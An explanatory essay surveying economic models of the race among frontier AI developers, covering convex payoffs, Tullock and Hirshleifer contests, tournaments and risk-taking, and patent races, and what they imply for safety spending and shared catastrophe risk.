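# Convex returns to capability and the stability of racing among frontier AI developers

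## What convex returns and an unstable race mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a few (the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and each wants to stay ahead of the rest. A payoff is convex in capability when each further gain in capability is worth more than the one before. If a slightly better model brings in much more money or power, a developer and its rivals may all have good reason to cut safety work for a small lead. Commentators often call such a race unstable and conclude that no promise to hold back could last. "Convex" and "unstable" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

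Models of the race start with how developers divide their resources. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) has each developer divide a stock of computing power among serving customers, capability research, which trains stronger models, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reduce the choice to speed against safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) but leaves less for safety. In Gan's model, a developer that speeds up keeps the gain but shares the danger with its rivals, because a catastrophe at any one developer, such as a loss of control over a powerful system, wipes out what every developer has at stake.

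### Hazard, best response and equilibrium

The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. Gan converts this into a probability of about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because each month's risk counts only if the earlier months passed safely. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with each gain in capability. Slowing down therefore improves safety in one way and worsens it in another, because the developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety but spends more months there.

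A developer's best response is the strategy that gives it the best outcome, taking its rivals' strategies as given. In an equilibrium, every developer is playing a best response, so none gains by changing only its own strategy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe how teams might reach an equilibrium by repeatedly lowering their safety a little in response to one another, until none gains by going further. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, see this as the obstacle to the calls to slow down that several company heads made or backed in September 2026, since each firm may reason that if it slows, a rival will press ahead.

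### Three things people call convex returns

The simplest form of convex returns is profit that accelerates as a developer's own capability grows. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed in a February 2025 post, *Three Observations*, that the value to society of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes a milder version, in which each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by a constant percentage and each unit of its rival's lowers it by a smaller one. Because a constant percentage of a growing profit is a growing amount, profit would accelerate even for a firm with no rivals.

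A steep prize, by contrast, exists only where there is a rival to beat. The key measure is decisiveness, meaning how strongly the chance of winning responds to a small lead. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. Decisiveness ranges from a lottery, where arriving first makes no difference, to winner-take-all, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the team with the highest score wins however small its lead. Uncertainty about the technology makes the prize less steep. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the smallest advantage guarantees victory only as that uncertainty approaches zero. A steep prize is not convex throughout, because a developer's chance of beating a single rival rises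 fastest when the two are level and flattens once it is far ahead.

Producing capability can also have increasing returns, because better models speed up the research that makes the next ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) starts from a standard equation in which capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to a power *r*. When *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and *A* would reach infinity at a finite date, which Ord takes as a sign that the equation must fail before then. If *r* is 2 and a leader is twelve months from that date, with a rival three months behind on the same path, the leader's capability is 1.25 times the rival's. Nine months later it is twice the rival's, and two months after that it is four times, although the rival is still three months behind. These increasing returns are in the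 technology rather than the payoffs, but they can help make the payoffs steep. Ord expects such a widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which payoff a developer faces. Suppose developer B stays at step 2 of a capability scale, and developer A earns 20 when level with B under each of three payoffs. Under the linear payoff, each step adds 10 to A's earnings. Under the convex payoff, each step doubles them. Under winner-take-all, whoever is ahead gets 40, and a tie splits the prize.

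| Payoff to A | One step behind | Level with B | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Worth of a one-step lead | Worth of a lead of a tenth of a step | B's loss when A takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Convex | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Winner-take-all | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Moving from level to a full step ahead gains A 20 under both the convex payoff and winner-take-all. The two differ for smaller leads, where winner-take-all still gives A the whole 20 but the convex payoff gives little more than the linear one. They also differ when a developer is already one step ahead, since another step gains it 40 under the convex payoff and nothing under winner-take-all.

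Suppose A can take the lead only by skipping safety work, and that a catastrophe would leave it with nothing. For a full step, A gains on average if the added probability of catastrophe is below one third under the linear payoff, or one half under the convex and winner-take-all payoffs. For a tenth of a step, the limit falls to about 5 percent under the linear payoff and 7 percent under the convex one, but stays at one half under winner-take-all. So a convex payoff that is not winner-take-all does not make a tiny lead worth a large risk. The winner-take-all gamble also does not increase the two developers' combined payoff, since A's gain is B's loss.

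A catastrophe destroys everything a developer already has, so its incentive to take another step depends on the percentage gain in its payoff. A payoff can be convex while its percentage gains shrink. Payoffs of 5, 20, 45 and 80 are convex because they rise by 15, 25 and 35, but the percentage gains fall from 300 to 125 to 78. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm whose rival has stopped keeps developing only while its profit's percentage growth rate exceeds the hazard. If its percentage gains shrink while the hazard holds steady or rises, it may well stop voluntarily. If its payoff doubles at every step, it stops only if the hazard climbs high enough. In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology. When the firms are level, a firm has two reasons to continue: the prize grows, and its share rises steeply with its lead.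 When its rival is far behind, the second reason fades and the first remains.

### Curvature depends on the scale

The table showed capability in equal steps. Nobody knows what an equal step of capability is, and a payoff that is convex on one scale can be linear on another.

Whether returns to capability are convex depends on how capability is measured. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the measure, starts from the exponential rise in METR's chart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, on which capability rises in a straight line over time. If a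 developer's revenue doubles every year, it is convex when plotted against the Epoch scale but a straight line when plotted against a time horizon that also doubles every year. If the horizon quadruples each year instead, revenue grows with the square root of the horizon, and the same business has diminishing returns to capability.

Percentage scores cause a different problem because they stop at 100. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers introduced the time horizon partly because bounded accuracy scores cannot show whether growth is exponential. Moving from 98 to 99 percent halves the errors but adds only one point to the score, so almost any payoff that keeps rising will look convex when plotted against scores near the top of the scale.

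The problem affects leads as well as payoffs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code at fixed intervals and cares about accuracy within each interval. The other wants the agent to complete the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate. As models improve, the first engineer sees less and less difference between frontier models and cheaper ones, since both approach 100 percent accuracy, while the second keeps seeing gains from the bigger models. Whether a lead is shrinking therefore depends on what the customer values. Fogelson and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that the distances between models mean anything.

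Altman's post shows that whether returns are convex can depend on the scale used to measure capability. He observes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If value grew exponentially with intelligence on this scale, it would grow as some power of resources. That power could be below one, in which case quadrupling the budget might only double the value. Returns to spending are convex only if value grows faster than that. The case for convexity therefore depends on Altman's claim that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, and the post offers no measurement to support it.

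It is safer to state payoffs per month of lead or per unit of resources, because months and dollars mean the same thing to every developer and don't require agreement on a capability index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) multiplies the response of demand to capability by the yearly advance of the frontier, which cancels the units of the index. The result is 2.27 log points a year on one capability index and 2.34 on another. This is only weak evidence that the approach works, since the two indices have a correlation of 0.95, but the units would cancel even if the indices were not alike.

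Measuring a lead in months also has a weakness when progress accelerates. Gan's full-speed scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the second half of that distance takes about three months. A three-month lead is therefore a far larger gap in capability at the end than at the start, so a payoff per month of lead should be stated for a specific date.

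### Three kinds of instability

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that any arms-control equilibrium between the United States and China in the early phase of superintelligence seemed "extremely unstable". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage and disputes his reasoning. Aschenbrenner mentions the incentive to race ahead, the fear that others will, and the chance that a country months behind would stay behind for good. These are three separate claims, and they also apply to companies.

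If the incentive to race is strong enough alone, no equilibrium with restraint exists. A developer does better by racing even when it is certain that its rivals will hold back, so more trust would not help. This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that this happens when the hazard is low relative to the growth in profit. Racing is then an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a level start is not. Assessing this kind of instability means determining whether the actual hazard and payoffs leave any equilibrium with restraint and, if they do not, what a common rule would have to change.

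Fear matters when restraint and racing are both equilibria. The textbook case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, but each would rather catch a rabbit alone than wait for a partner who fails to turn up. In the LessWrong post's model, a developer that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster. The race becomes a stag hunt when disaster is likely enough that each developer prefers to hold back if its rival does. The threshold probability is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find a middle range of hazard in which both pacing and racing are equilibria, and a higher range in which pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. In the middle range, a rumour of a rival's secret progress could move developers from restraint to racing even if the payoffs stayed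 the same. The relevant questions are how large a shock restraint can withstand and whether developers can return to it afterwards.

Aschenbrenner's remaining worry is about falling permanently behind. A race is unstable in this sense when small leads grow until one developer dominates. Increasing returns do not guarantee that. If two developers follow the same growth path, one three months after the other, the lead stays at three months however fast the capability gap widens. For the lead to grow in months, being ahead has to bring something the laggard lacks, such as revenue that buys more chips, or the laggard has to give up. Even if one developer comes to dominate, it may not abandon restraint, because a developer with no close rival has less to lose by slowing down. The questions to settle are whether a lead of a few months tends to lengthen or close, and whether developers cut safety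 while the outcome is still open.

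## How the steepness of a prize sets effort and risk-taking

While a race is still open, each developer has to decide how much to spend on winning and how much risk to take. Economists study such decisions with contest models, in which players can't recover their effort whether they win or lose, and more effort improves a player's chance of winning the prize. Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980, about players bidding for a political favour. In an AI race, effort would mean money spent on chips, data and researchers.

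### The Tullock contest

Suppose *n* players compete for a prize worth *V*. Player *i* spends xᵢ and wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent *r* measures decisiveness. When *r* is 0, spending makes no difference. When *r* is 1, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and when *r* is above 1, small leads count for more. If one of two players spends 10 percent more than the other, its chance of winning is 52 percent when *r* is 1, 57 percent when *r* is 3 and 72 percent when *r* is 10.

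A player's average profit is V·pᵢ − xᵢ, so it should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. Differentiating the formula for pᵢ turns this into the condition

V · r · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / xᵢ = 1

If all players spend the same amount *x*, each wins with probability 1/n, and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals (n − 1)/n². Solving for *x* gives

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Spending therefore rises in proportion to both the prize and its decisiveness. Each player wins V/n on average, which leaves it a profit of (V/n) × [1 − r(n − 1)/n]. The profit turns negative once *r* exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two players and 1.25 for five. Beyond that limit a player would do better to spend nothing, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium. For two players and a prize of 100, it gives these results:

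| Decisiveness *r* | Spending per player | Total spending | Average profit per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 (not an equilibrium) | 75 | 150 | −25 |

Each player wins half the time in every row, so the extra spending at higher values of *r* doesn't improve either player's chances. A rule that halved both players' spending would leave those chances unchanged and make both players better off.

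### When no level of effort is stable

At *r* = 3 the formula has each player spending 75. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, show that neither player gains by spending slightly more or slightly less than this. But each loses 25 on average, so either would do better to quit. Once one quits, its rival can win with almost no spending and cuts back accordingly, which makes it worthwhile for the first player to return. No pair of fixed spending levels is stable.

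The condition for the last dollar implies that an active player spends V·r·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This exceeds its expected winnings of V·pᵢ unless its chance of winning is at least (r − 1)/r. At *r* = 3 that is two thirds, and two players cannot both have a two-thirds chance. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses this argument to prove that no equilibrium in fixed efforts exists when *r* is above 2 for every player, even if the players differ. At most one player could be active, and a lone player would always want to spend less.

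With three or more players, making a prize steeper can cause some to drop out before the others' spending becomes unstable. Take three players, a prize of 100 and *r* = 1.8, which is above the three-player limit of 1.5. If two of them spend 45 each, the third would lose money at any level of spending, so it stays out, and neither of the other two gains by changing what it spends.

Above *r* = 2, an equilibrium still exists if players can use mixed strategies, choosing among several levels of effort with fixed probabilities so that rivals cannot predict their choice. Baye and colleagues proved this for the two-player contest and showed that average total spending in such an equilibrium never exceeds the prize. In an experiment they cite, players at *r* = 3 spent 84 percent of the prize, compared with the 150 percent given by the formula.

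*Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) calculates how players randomise their spending. With *r* = 3 and a prize of 100, each player spends about 60 with probability 79 percent, about 14 with probability 14 percent, and smaller sums otherwise. Amounts between 14 and 60 do worse because they are too small to beat a rival that spends 60 and larger than necessary against one that spends little, which Ewerhart describes as a disadvantage of being "halfhearted". Average spending is 50 per player and average profit is zero. In about 63 percent of contests both players spend 60, so together they pay 120 for a prize worth 100.

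As *r* grows without limit, the contest becomes a winner-take-all auction in which the highest bidder takes the prize and everyone pays their bid (an all-pay auction). Baye and colleagues show that each of two players is then equally likely to bid any amount from zero to the full value of the prize, so the average bid is still 50. Once *r* has passed 2, a steeper prize changes how widely the two players' spending varies but does not raise their average spending.

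A steep prize thus removes the settled outcome, in the sense that no fixed level of effort remains at which both players are content to stay. This matters even if a company does not choose its plan at random, as long as its rivals cannot tell which of several plans it has adopted. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) finds something similar in a related family of contests, where the players' responses to each other amplify small deviations instead of damping them when the equilibrium in fixed efforts fails. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both players race and each can predict that the other will.

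Contests that are not steep on their own can also combine to make a steep prize. Suppose two players fight seven battles, each with *r* = 1, and whoever wins most of them takes a prize of 100. A battle decides the outcome only if the other six split evenly, which happens 31 percent of the time between equal players. Winning it is therefore worth about 31, and the Tullock formula has each player spend a quarter of that, or about 8. Each player would then spend about 55 over seven battles but win only 50 on average, so these efforts are not an equilibrium. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) shows that if the players instead divide the prize in proportion to battles won, an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists for any number of battles as long as *r* is at most 1. If the AI company that leads in most markets ends up with all of them, the overall prize may be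 steeper than competition in any single market suggests.

### When only the gap counts

In a Tullock contest the odds depend on the ratio of efforts, so spending one million against two is as lopsided as spending one billion against two. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference counts. Player 1's chance against player 2 is

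p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

where *k* is the decisiveness of the contest. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from axioms. The main one requires that a contest between two players should not depend on what a third does. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain what separates the two forms. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, the ratio form follows. If adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged, the difference form does.

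The choice of form determines whether both players spending nothing can be an equilibrium. It cannot be one in the ratio form, because if neither player spends anything, a single dollar raises a player's chance of winning from one half to certainty. In the difference form, the first dollar adds only about V·k/4 to expected winnings. Hirshleifer's example has a prize of 100 and *k* = 0.04, so the first dollar earns back exactly one dollar, and both players can spend nothing and keep an average of 50 each. If the prize doubles, the next dollar from any tie earns back two, however much both players have already spent. Each player keeps outbidding the other until one would rather quit, and the equilibrium is again mixed.

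Unequal stakes can make a contest less intense. When one player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, with *k* still at 0.04, Hirshleifer finds that the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing but keeps a 7 percent chance of winning. In a Tullock contest with the same stakes and *r* = 1, the second player would still spend 16 and the first 64, according to the general solution in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026). In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun extend the difference form to more players with unequal stakes. They find that at most one player is active unless luck plays only a small part, in which case some players randomise.

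Whether the ratio or the difference form fits AI depends partly on the scale of measurement. Jia and colleagues note that the difference form becomes the ratio form when effort enters as a logarithm. If Altman is right that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, a contest decided by the gap in intelligence is a Tullock contest in resources, with *r* equal to *k*. Complete restraint could then look like an equilibrium on the intelligence scale only because that scale has no point for zero resources. Gan avoids the problem by applying the difference form to the dates when developers reach a milestone, so a month's head start brings the same odds whether the milestone comes early or late.

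### Why luck softens competition

Both kinds of contest allow for luck without specifying where it enters. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) models it explicitly. Two workers each produce an output equal to their effort plus a random amount. The worker with the higher output receives a prize W₁ and the other receives W₂, regardless of the margin of victory.

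Extra effort pays off only if it turns a narrow defeat into a win. When both workers make the same effort, the chance of this per unit of extra effort is g(0), the probability density of the difference in their luck at a tie. Each worker therefore raises effort until

marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Raising both prizes by the same amount does not change effort, because only the gap between them enters the equation. Suppose the gap is 100 and each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Then g(0) is about 0.028, and an extra unit of effort is worth 2.8. If the standard deviation doubles to 20, close finishes become half as common and the extra unit is worth 1.4. Jia and colleagues similarly treat a low exponent *r* in the Tullock contest as a sign of a noisy contest.

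Variance is not always the right measure of luck, however. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares luck that clusters around zero with luck that clusters at the two extremes. The second has higher variance, yet it produces the same effort among two or three players and more effort among four or more. With many players, the winner has usually had very good luck, and if luck clusters at the extremes, several players are likely to finish close together at the top. More luck is certain to reduce effort for any number of players and prizes only if it spreads outcomes farther apart at every point of the distribution.

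A settled equilibrium also requires enough luck. Drugov and Ryvkin note that with too little luck, players start dropping out and effort falls. In an AI race, uncertainty about which research approach will work may therefore reduce the reward for slightly outspending a rival and keep weaker developers from giving up.

### Why a steep prize rewards gambles

Lazear and Rosen took the amount of luck as given, but a developer can choose how much to rely on it, either by scaling up a method that already works or by betting on an untested one. This example uses the invented payoffs introduced earlier, with developer B fixed at step 2 of the capability scale. Developer A can stay where it is or take a gamble that moves it one step up or down with equal probability. The gamble does not change A's average capability.

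| Payoff to A | One step behind: stay / gamble | Level with B: stay / gamble | One step ahead: stay / gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 / 10 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 30 |
| Convex | 10 / 12.5 | 20 / 25 | 40 / 50 |
| Winner-take-all | 0 / 10 | 20 / 20 | 40 / 30 |

Under the convex payoff, the gamble is worth more from every position than getting its average outcome for certain, because a step up adds more to the payoff than a step down takes away. When A is level with B, it would gamble even with a chance of success only slightly above one third, though it would then lose almost a third of a step on average. The leader gains the most from gambling in absolute terms.

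Winner-take-all gives the leader the opposite incentive. A developer that is behind has nothing to lose from taking risks and may catch up, while one that is ahead can only lose its lead. If the prize is steep but luck also matters, the incentive is less extreme. Suppose developer A is 10 points behind, and the difference in the two developers' luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A wins 16 percent of the time. If it picks a riskier project that doubles the standard deviation, it wins 31 percent of the time. The riskier project would still improve A's chance of winning if it were worse on average, as long as it was less than 10 points worse. For a developer 40 points behind, doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of winning only from almost nothing to about 2 percent.

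A laggard can also increase the spread by avoiding the leader's approach. If it copies the leader, the two tend to succeed and fail together, and the laggard stays behind. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that the laggard therefore chooses a less promising path, which lets the leader pull further ahead on average. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson) finds a similar pattern in a contest over time, where patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead.

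Evenly matched players gain nothing directly from a gamble under winner-take-all, as the table shows, but they can still have a reason to take one if they choose their effort afterwards. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, lets players in a Lazear-Rosen tournament choose both effort and risk, and finds that the only equilibrium has too much risk and little effort. More luck lowers g(0), so both players can put in less effort while each still wins half the time. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) gives the same account of evenly matched rational players, but finds that overconfident players may take less risk. Hvide also shows that giving the same prize to the most moderate output instead of the highest can restore high effort and low risk.

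### What these models need before they bear on safety

None of these contests includes a choice about safety. Effort costs money but endangers nobody, and a failed gamble only leaves the player further behind. An untested training method may be commercially risky but harmless. So although a steep prize makes companies overspend on chips or bet on long shots, it does not follow that they will cut safety work.

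That conclusion requires a model with a safety-speed trade-off, in which a developer progresses more slowly when it spends more on safety, and a hazard that depends on the developers' choices. Even a developer that cares only about profit then has a reason to slow down, because it would lose the prize in a catastrophe. But it ignores the hazard externality, the part of the danger that falls on its rivals.

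Gan adds a shared hazard to the difference-form contest to show how decisiveness affects the danger. In the full-speed scenario described earlier, three developers finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If the contest is half as decisive, they take 29 months and the probability falls to 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, they take 15 months and the probability rises to 81 percent. The increase is small because in that case the developers put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. Developers cannot cut safety research, which is fixed at 5 percent of computing power in all three scenarios, so decisiveness affects the danger only through speed. These scenarios are illustrative rather than estimates of the actual risk.

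## Patent races and what a small lead does

The contests described so far happen all at once, but frontier developers compete over years and can watch each other's releases, so each can speed up, slow down or give up as its position changes. Economists developed much of the theory of such responses in the 1980s using models of patent races, in which firms do research until one makes a discovery and takes the prize.

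### A race in which nobody can be ahead

*Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm *i* chooses a level of research xᵢ at the start, at a cost of c(xᵢ). The first firm to succeed receives a prize worth *V*. xᵢ is also the firm's discovery rate, the probability per unit of time that it succeeds if no firm has succeeded yet. Dasgupta and Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980.

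Let *X* be the sum of all the firms' discovery rates and ρ the rate at which they discount the future. The race is still open at time *t* with probability e^(−Xt), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−ρt) today. Firm *i* wins in a short interval dt with probability xᵢ dt. Adding up these chances over all dates gives its expected payoff:

xᵢV / (ρ + X) − c(xᵢ)

Without discounting, the first term is the prize times the firm's share of total research, as in a Tullock contest with *r* equal to 1. Although the winner takes everything, a firm that does slightly more research has only a slightly better chance of winning.

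Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also called *Market structure and innovation*, had them pay continuously until somebody succeeds. Leaving aside fixed costs, the payoff becomes

(xᵢV − c(xᵢ)) / (ρ + X)

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives the equilibrium conditions for both versions. With a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a research cost of x²/2, they give these discovery rates per firm:

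| Firms in the race | Cost paid at the start | Cost paid as the race runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two, maximising joint profit | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Two, competing | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Three, competing | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Five, competing | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Two competing firms do at least about twice as much research as they would if they cooperated. Part of what each firm gains by speeding up is business stealing, meaning profit taken from its rival. Each firm counts this as a benefit, but it adds nothing to their joint profit. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) point out in *Dynamic R&D Competition* that the extra research is also wasteful for society if the prize equals the discovery's value to society.

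More rivals have opposite effects in the two columns. A firm that pays at the start buys less research when another rival enters, because its research is less likely to win the prize. A firm that pays as the race runs raises its effort until

marginal cost of effort = V − value of still being in the race

An extra rival lowers the value of still being in the race, so a firm gains more by winning now and works harder. Its total cost can still fall because the race ends sooner. In the right-hand column, the expected cost per firm drops from 0.16 with two firms to 0.09 with five. A developer's spending on data centres resembles the costs in Loury's model, while its spending on salaries and rented chips resembles those in Lee and Wilde's, so these models don't show whether another competitor makes each developer try harder.

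These models also cannot show the effect of a lead, because a firm's discovery rate depends only on its current research and not on what it has learned. If nobody has succeeded after five years, every firm's prospects are the same as on the first day. Economists call such a race memoryless.

### How a small lead can make a rival give up

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), two firms do research at the same fixed pace, and a firm's discovery rate rises with the time it has already spent on research. Firm 1 starts slightly earlier than firm 2. The prize is big enough for one firm to profit, but not for two firms that both continue until discovery. Research loses money early on, when success is unlikely, and a firm accepts those losses for better odds later.

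Suppose both firms stay in the race. As they gain experience, each approaches a point beyond which it would rather continue than quit, even against a rival that never leaves. Firm 1 reaches that point first because it started first. Firm 2 then quits, because it knows firm 1 will stay and it would still lose money by continuing. Firm 1 can foresee this, so it would not quit just before that point, when it only has to wait a little longer for firm 2 to leave. Firm 2 can foresee that too, so it has no reason to wait. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so firm 2 drops out at the start and firm 1 proceeds as a monopolist.

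Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, because the head start can be arbitrarily small. Firm 2 gives up even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as firm 1's. The argument fails if firm 2 can commit to staying in the race whatever happens, because firm 1 would then leave.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, likewise found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their firms take turns advancing towards a finishing line, and each chooses how far to move. If firm A can profitably finish in one move and firm B cannot, A is safe because it can finish first. The same argument extends to positions farther back. Vickers explains that a firm farther from the line can still deter its rival if it values the prize more, discounts the future less or does research more efficiently.

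### What keeps a follower in the race

A follower competes if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by splitting the research into two stages, with luck deciding who completes the first. The less experienced firm may finish that stage first, which they call leapfrogging. Its chance of winning then jumps above its rival's, and the former leader may drop out. If luck matters enough in the first stage, both firms compete even though the prize cannot pay for two complete research programmes.

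A follower can also catch up unseen. In another of their models, discovery takes a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can take no step, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival did only when the period is over. With a prize of 100, a cost of 5 for one step and a cost of 12 for two, the model gives these results:

| Steps left | Value to the leader | Value to the follower | What the firms do |
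|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 14 | 14 | Both take two steps |
| 5 and 6 | 73 | 0 | The leader takes two steps 54 percent of the time and otherwise one; the follower quits 96 percent of the time |
| 4 and 6 | 80 | 0 | The leader takes one step; the follower quits |

A follower two steps behind quits because, even if the leader takes only one step, the follower would still be one step behind at the end of the period, and that position is worth nothing. A follower one step behind can draw level if the leader takes only one step. The leader therefore moves faster just often enough that the follower's expected gain from trying to catch up is no more than the cost.

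The length of a period is the monitoring lag, the time before rivals can see that a firm has sped up. Halving the lag halves the gap at which a follower still competes. As the lag approaches zero, firms compete only when they are exactly level. AI developers have such a lag because, as Fudenberg and Koh observe, their internal models can be ahead of their released ones. If the logic of the patent race applies, this secrecy keeps followers competing longer than they would under perfect transparency.

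### Why effort usually peaks when firms are close

In these models a follower either competes or leaves. When progress is uncertain at every step, it may instead continue with less effort. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Vickers computed an example in which the first firm to complete three steps wins. The figures here are for a prize of 100. Effort is the rate at which a firm completes steps, and the chances of winning follow from these rates.

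| Steps left: leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 and 2 | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 31 | 19 | 77% |
| 1 and 1 | 67 | 67 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 38 | 25 | 80% |
| 1 and 3 | 17 | 7 | 94% |

A leader one step from the prize makes only about a quarter as much effort when its rival has three steps left as when its rival has one. Completing the next step matters most when the firms are level, because it then decides or nearly decides the race. When the gap is wide, the leader will probably win whichever firm completes the next step.

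Grossman and Shapiro reach similar conclusions for a race with two equally difficult stages. If the follower catches up, both firms speed up. A firm that first takes the lead may or may not speed up. It is closer to the prize, which encourages effort, but its rival may slow down, which makes hurrying less necessary. In most of their simulations, the new leader sped up and the firm that fell behind either slowed down or left the race.

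This pattern depends on how past work helps. In a race with stages, research that has not completed a stage leaves nothing behind. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets accumulated knowledge *z* contribute directly to discovery alongside current effort *u*:

discovery rate = λu + γz^ψ

Setting γ to zero gives the memoryless race. When γ is positive, a firm with plenty of knowledge can cut its effort and still have a good chance of winning, while a firm with little knowledge needs more effort. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, and total spending need not peak when the firms are level. The follower may work less than the leader early on, but only if knowledge has increasing returns (ψ above 1). Doraszelski's example of catching up is the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the public Human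 Genome Project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003.

Laboratory evidence is also mixed. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that average effort was highest when players were tied. *Racing with uncertainty*, a test of the 1987 Harris-Vickers model of the same name, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind.

### When leads grow and when they shrink

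A patent race ends with one discovery, but AI developers compete again with each new generation of models. An early winner may keep winning, which economists call increasing dominance, or the lead may change hands repeatedly.

Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that an established monopolist has a stronger incentive than a new entrant to win the next patent. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 alone, but each firm would earn 44 if they competed. The monopolist would pay up to 56 to keep the entrant out, while the entrant would pay at most 44 to get in. The monopolist wins because competition would reduce the firms' total profit. But Vickers shows that this advantage can disappear when there are several ways into the market. If either of two patents would let the entrant in, the monopolist has to outbid it on both, which would cost 88 to protect 56.

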